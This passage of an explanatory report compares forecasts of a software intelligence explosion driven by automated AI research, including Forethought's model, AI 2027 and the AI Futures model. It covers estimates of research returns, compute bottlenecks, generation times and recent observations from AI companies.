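The other variant starts before full automation. AI initially speeds up software progress by 10%, and this boost grows over five years to the full initial speed-up. Because software is less advanced at the start, Forethought raises the median r to 1.7 and moves the ceiling to between 9 and 19 years away. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changes, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. Davidson said in the comments that gradual automation would make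 takeoff slower if the inputs were unchanged, so the increase comes from the new values of r and the ceiling. He also called this variant "probably the best one", so the 32% deserves as much weight as the headline 20%.

The main model conservatively assumes that compute stays fixed. In reply to a reader, Davidson estimated that continued growth in compute would add half a year to a year of progress to each year of the explosion. At tenfold growth per year, that is 0.5 to 1 OOM. More compute would also make the fastest progress come sooner, but the total gain would still be limited once r fell below 1. Forethought has since published a calculator that keeps training and inference compute growing after automation. It shows how automation can speed up progress even if the software feedback loop doesn't accelerate by itself.

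Data could push the results the other way. Davidson called the model's treatment of data one of its biggest weaknesses. Recent AI progress drew on a huge existing stock of internet text, and automated researchers would have to find or create new data. The model doesn't simulate how they would do this.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures model

AI 2027 used a different method to forecast takeoff. It defined a series of AI milestones, estimated how long human researchers would take to get from each to the next, and divided those times by a "progress multiplier", the factor by which AI speeds up the work. The multiplier reaches 2,000 at the last milestone. It compares AI with humans working on the problems that remain at that stage, which are much harder than today's, so it doesn't mean that effective compute grows 2,000 times as fast as it does now.

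Forethought converted the AI 2027 forecast into years of recent progress. In the median forecast, AI goes from a superhuman coder to a superintelligent AI researcher in 8 months, which Forethought estimates is 6 years of progress. AI then becomes superintelligent in every field within another 5 months, which might be 4 more years of progress. If each year of recent progress is a tenfold increase in effective compute, growth averages about 9 OOMs per year over both the first 8 months and the full 13. Forethought's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than this. The conversion is rough, and the AI 2027 forecasters say their estimates rely heavily on intuition.

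The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, has since made its forecast less aggressive. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) focuses on research taste, the ability to choose promising research directions and learn from experiments. It describes acceleration by how long AI takes to double its contribution to research speed. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if only research taste improves. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and 17% are at least as aggressive as the AI 2027 median.

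These ratios can be roughly converted to values of r in Forethought's model, where the corresponding ratio is 2^(1/r − 1). A ratio of 0.7 matches an r of about 2, and 1.2 matches an r of about 0.8, compared with Forethought's median r of 1.2. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks software progress is less likely to accelerate, giving it a 38% chance compared with Forethought's 58%.

Its forecasts of very fast takeoff are closer to Forethought's, partly because its model lets compute keep growing. With one forecaster's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence in under a year. The forecaster raised this to 30% after adjusting for factors outside the model. If the gap between those milestones is about ten years of recent progress, as Forethought estimated for similar milestones in AI 2027, crossing it in a year would require effective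 compute to grow by about 10 orders of magnitude. Forethought's main model puts the chance of that much growth in a year at about 20%, and its gradual variant puts it at 32%.

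## Evidence on research returns and compute bottlenecks

Forethought's forecast assumes that the median r is just above 1 and that extra AI labour can speed up software progress without limit even though compute stays fixed. Evidence on r comes from the history of software in a few fields. There is less evidence on compute bottlenecks, and researchers disagree about whether one would end an acceleration almost at once or only after several orders of magnitude of progress.

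### Estimating r from past progress

When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard halved about every 9 months between 2012 and 2022. If research effort doubled every 12.6 months over that period, software doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of effort, so r was 1.4.

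Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) used a more elaborate statistical method in *Estimating Idea Production* because simple division can mislead. In computer chess, they think simple division overstates returns, probably by a lot. For computer vision, they measured research effort by counting the researchers who had published on both vision and deep learning. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists the central estimates shown here.

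| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The estimate for computer chess, the field with the best data, is 0.8. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant field. The chess, logic and linear-programming software doesn't depend on deep learning, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures savings in data rather than compute. But the interval for computer vision includes values above and below 1, so it doesn't establish whether progress would accelerate.

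*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applied the method to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields again include values below 1.

Ho and Whitfill measured effort by counting papers in each field, which misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. In natural-log units per year, compute spending grew by 1.3, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by about 1.1. Giving compute two-thirds of the weight puts growth in research input at 1.15, which implies an r of about 0.96. This leaves out academic research,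 which probably grew more slowly, so the true r could be higher.

### How Forethought gets from 1.4 to 1.2

Forethought starts from the computer-vision estimate and makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable (×2) | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, prompting and other improvements after training (×1.45) | 4 |
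| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found a doubling time of 9 months, but OpenAI found 16 months when it held the level of capability fixed. For the last step, Forethought assumes that r falls steadily to zero over the 10 OOMs to the software ceiling, and that software progress covers about 3 of those OOMs by 2030.

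The final value of r is close to the first only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Each adjustment multiplies r, so an error in any of them changes the final value by the same proportion. Without the factor of 2 for capability, for example, r would be 0.6 and software progress would slow down after full automation.

Eth and Davidson made a similar but looser estimate five months earlier. They put r at roughly 1 to 4 before adjusting for fixed hardware and 0.5 to 2 after, and gave a 30–60% chance that software progress would accelerate with hardware held constant.

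### How fast progress would accelerate

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) works out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply if they still held after full automation. Its many co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Tom Davidson is also a co-author, so the paper's agreement with Forethought isn't fully independent.

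Once AI does all the research, research labour grows in proportion to software. The growth rate of software is then proportional to S^(λ − β), where S is the level of software, λ is the exponent on research effort and β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before.

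For the pace to rise tenfold, software must double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues start from the recent doubling time of 4.5 months and add up nine doublings:

4.5 months × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Today's doubling time of 4.5 months equals 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of software progress per year. After about a year and a half, a year's progress at that pace would take five weeks, so software alone would contribute about 8 OOMs per year. The equation puts no upper limit on the pace, which would reach infinity after about 19 months, so 8 OOMs per year is not an estimate of the peak.

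The result depends heavily on λ. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, the opposite of a parallelisation penalty. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic and trust only the ratio of λ to β, but the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β. The table varies λ while keeping Chan and colleagues' ratio, which makes r 1.39. The last two rows are calculated from their equation.

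| λ | Doublings before the pace rises tenfold | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 (Chan and colleagues) | 8.5 | 17 months |
| 0.6 (Forethought's parallelisation penalty) | 20 | 3 years |
| 0.3 (Forethought's exponent on labour alone) | 40 | 6 years |

Forty doublings are 12 orders of magnitude, which is about as much as Davidson and colleagues estimated software could improve. So with a realistic parallelisation penalty, software might approach its limit before the feedback loop had increased the pace of progress tenfold.

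However, Chan and colleagues start from today's pace and leave out the initial speed-up, even though they estimate that one developer's compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Forethought's median speed-up of 8 would cut the 17 months to about two months and the six years to nine months.

The supplement gives several reasons why estimates of r could be wrong. Past software gains came while compute was growing quickly, so the estimates may credit researchers with gains that depended on more compute. Existing estimates also measure the efficiency of training AI rather than of running it. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after training, and because a more capable researcher may be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Economists have tested these equations only where growth was a few percent a year.

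### How scarce compute could cap the pace

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour can't easily replace experiments, adding more researchers eventually stops helping. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity function, in which L is research labour, K is compute for experiments and both equal 1 today:

pace of progress = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Forethought assumes ρ = 0, which means more labour can raise the pace without limit. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, so with K fixed at 1 the pace can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ). That limit is 4 times today's pace at ρ = −0.5 and 32 times at ρ = −0.2.

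The table converts these caps into OOMs per year using current software progress of 0.5 to 1.0 OOMs per year. It also shows the caps when compute has two-thirds of the weight, which is Ho and Whitfill's estimate of its share of research spending. They based this estimate on OpenAI's 2024 budget of about $1 billion for research compute and $700 million for salaries, adjusted for equity and non-research staff. Forethought published the caps for equal weights at −0.5 and −0.2, and the other figures follow from the formula.

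| ρ | Cap with equal weights | OOMs per year | Cap with two-thirds weight on compute | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4× | 2–4 | 2.3× | 1.1–2.3 |
| −0.4 | 6× | 3–6 | 2.8× | 1.4–2.8 |
| −0.2 | 32× | 16–32 | 7.6× | 4–8 |

These limits assume unlimited labour and don't account for improvements getting harder to find. At 32 OOMs per year, the estimated room for software improvement would run out in under five months.

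Even without a hard cap, scarce compute lowers r. Ho and Whitfill point out that if compute has two-thirds of the weight and stops growing, r falls to a third of its estimated value. Their central estimates would drop to between 0.4 and 0.6. Forethought's adjustment for the same problem reduces r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If Forethought had used Ho and Whitfill's reduction and kept its other steps, its median r would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

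If r is below 1, the initial speed-up alone would set the peak, and that speed-up would also be smaller. Forethought's equation gives a speed-up of 15× when labour and compute have equal weight, but about 6× when compute has two-thirds of the weight. Applied to current rates of software progress, a 6× speed-up would give a peak of 3 to 6 OOMs per year.

### Would an explosion last less than one OOM?

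Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued for a strong compute bottleneck in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). They accept that software progress would be about as likely as not to accelerate if research needed only researchers. But of the fields they compared, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at about 3–4× per year, which suggests that software progress needs experiments. They add that software libraries and coding tools have already automated much of the programming in research without a dramatic acceleration.

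Erdil and Barnett used an estimate of ρ from US manufacturing because no good estimate existed for AI research. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. They write that this value would limit a software explosion to less than one order of magnitude of improvement.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that he couldn't tell where this figure came from. It looks reasonable as a claim about how long progress would accelerate, based on a calculation from the constant-elasticity function. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, progress accelerates only if λ ÷ β is above 2 at today's level of labour, or above 3.5 once labour has grown tenfold. Forethought's median values put the ratio at 2.4, so the acceleration would end before labour had grown tenfold.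 Software could still improve by more than one order of magnitude after that, but at a falling pace.

Davidson mainly objected that manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their data cover more workers, but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also show weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise in days or weeks.

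Davidson also argued that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. The number of experiments the world can run at close to the size of the largest training runs has fallen over the past decade, because those runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. Davidson noted that software progress hasn't slowed down despite this, in response to the possible objection that only experiments of that size matter and that their number would stay fixed.

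Finally, Davidson found the caps implausibly low. After discussing with AI researchers what unlimited labour could do, such as designing better experiments, running them at smaller scale and stopping failures early, he concluded that a cap below 10× was implausible and one below 30× somewhat implausible. He therefore thought ρ was most likely between −0.2 and 0. This range rests on the same kind of judgement as Forethought's estimate of the initial speed-up, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

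Davidson concluded that compute probably wouldn't block an explosion in its early stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown by about 5 orders of magnitude. The difference appears larger under the formula. Full automation, as Forethought defines it, multiplies research labour by 900, which raises the pace 30-fold at ρ = 0 but only 10-fold at −0.2. At −0.2, with Forethought's median λ and β, progress would stop accelerating once labour reached about five times today's level, well before full automation, so the initial speed-up would again determine the peak growth rate.

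In his overall forecast, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute by at least 5 orders of magnitude in under a year.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor at AI companies. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, a period when compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The more companies respond to that change by increasing compute per employee, the higher the elasticity. A value below 1 means that fixed compute caps the pace of research, however much labor is added.

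Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which implies no cap. They then assume that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. Under this assumption, the estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments grows too.

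Neither estimate is conclusive. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-scale experiments constant. The second regression also has training compute on both sides, which by itself tends to push the estimate towards zero. The baseline is less fragile, but its elasticity drops to 0.89, just below 1, when compute prices are calculated differently.

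### Generation time and the shape of growth

Even with plenty of compute, each improvement takes time to feed into the next. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time". It ranges from seconds for changes to the software around a model, to months for a better pretraining run, to decades for a new chipmaking technology.

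Equations like Chan and colleagues' treat improvement as continuous, so any lasting acceleration of this kind leads to infinity on a definite date. Ord shows that this need not happen if progress comes in discrete generations. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any date, so software stays finite however much each one adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. Software reaches infinity only if generation times shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

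If each training run is shorter than the last, as in Forethought's retraining variant, infinitely many runs could fit into a finite time. In an example from Eth and Davidson, the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, so all the runs would finish within 20 months. Ord thinks that generation times would reach a floor long before then.

Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly go through several phases. It would speed up while AI shortens the generation time, continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once that time reaches its minimum, and slow as software nears its limits. The peak growth rate in the steady phase is the number of OOMs gained per generation divided by the minimum generation time. For example, if each generation improved software tenfold, growth would be 4 OOMs per year with a minimum generation time of three months, or 12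 OOMs per year with a minimum of one month.

Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can't prove which path growth will follow. An r above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but returns could change later.

### What AI companies have observed so far

AI now does much of the work inside the leading AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures, which show AI's share of approved code rising from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with no more than broad direction from people, and by August it did 26%. These figures indicate how close full automation might be, but they don't measure how much faster software improves.

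Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its own AI progress hadn't sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This is evidence about the initial speed-up, and suggests that automating most coding speeds up research only a little while people still do other essential work. It provides little evidence about r after full automation, when that human work would no longer hold progress back.

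Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains (reported by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). His remark also concerns the speed-up from partial automation, but he gave no number, so we can't tell from it whether the pace had changed since October or by how much.

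Epoch AI tested a harder part of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method. The test is relevant to when full automation begins, because Forethought's model starts only when AI can match human researchers at work like this.
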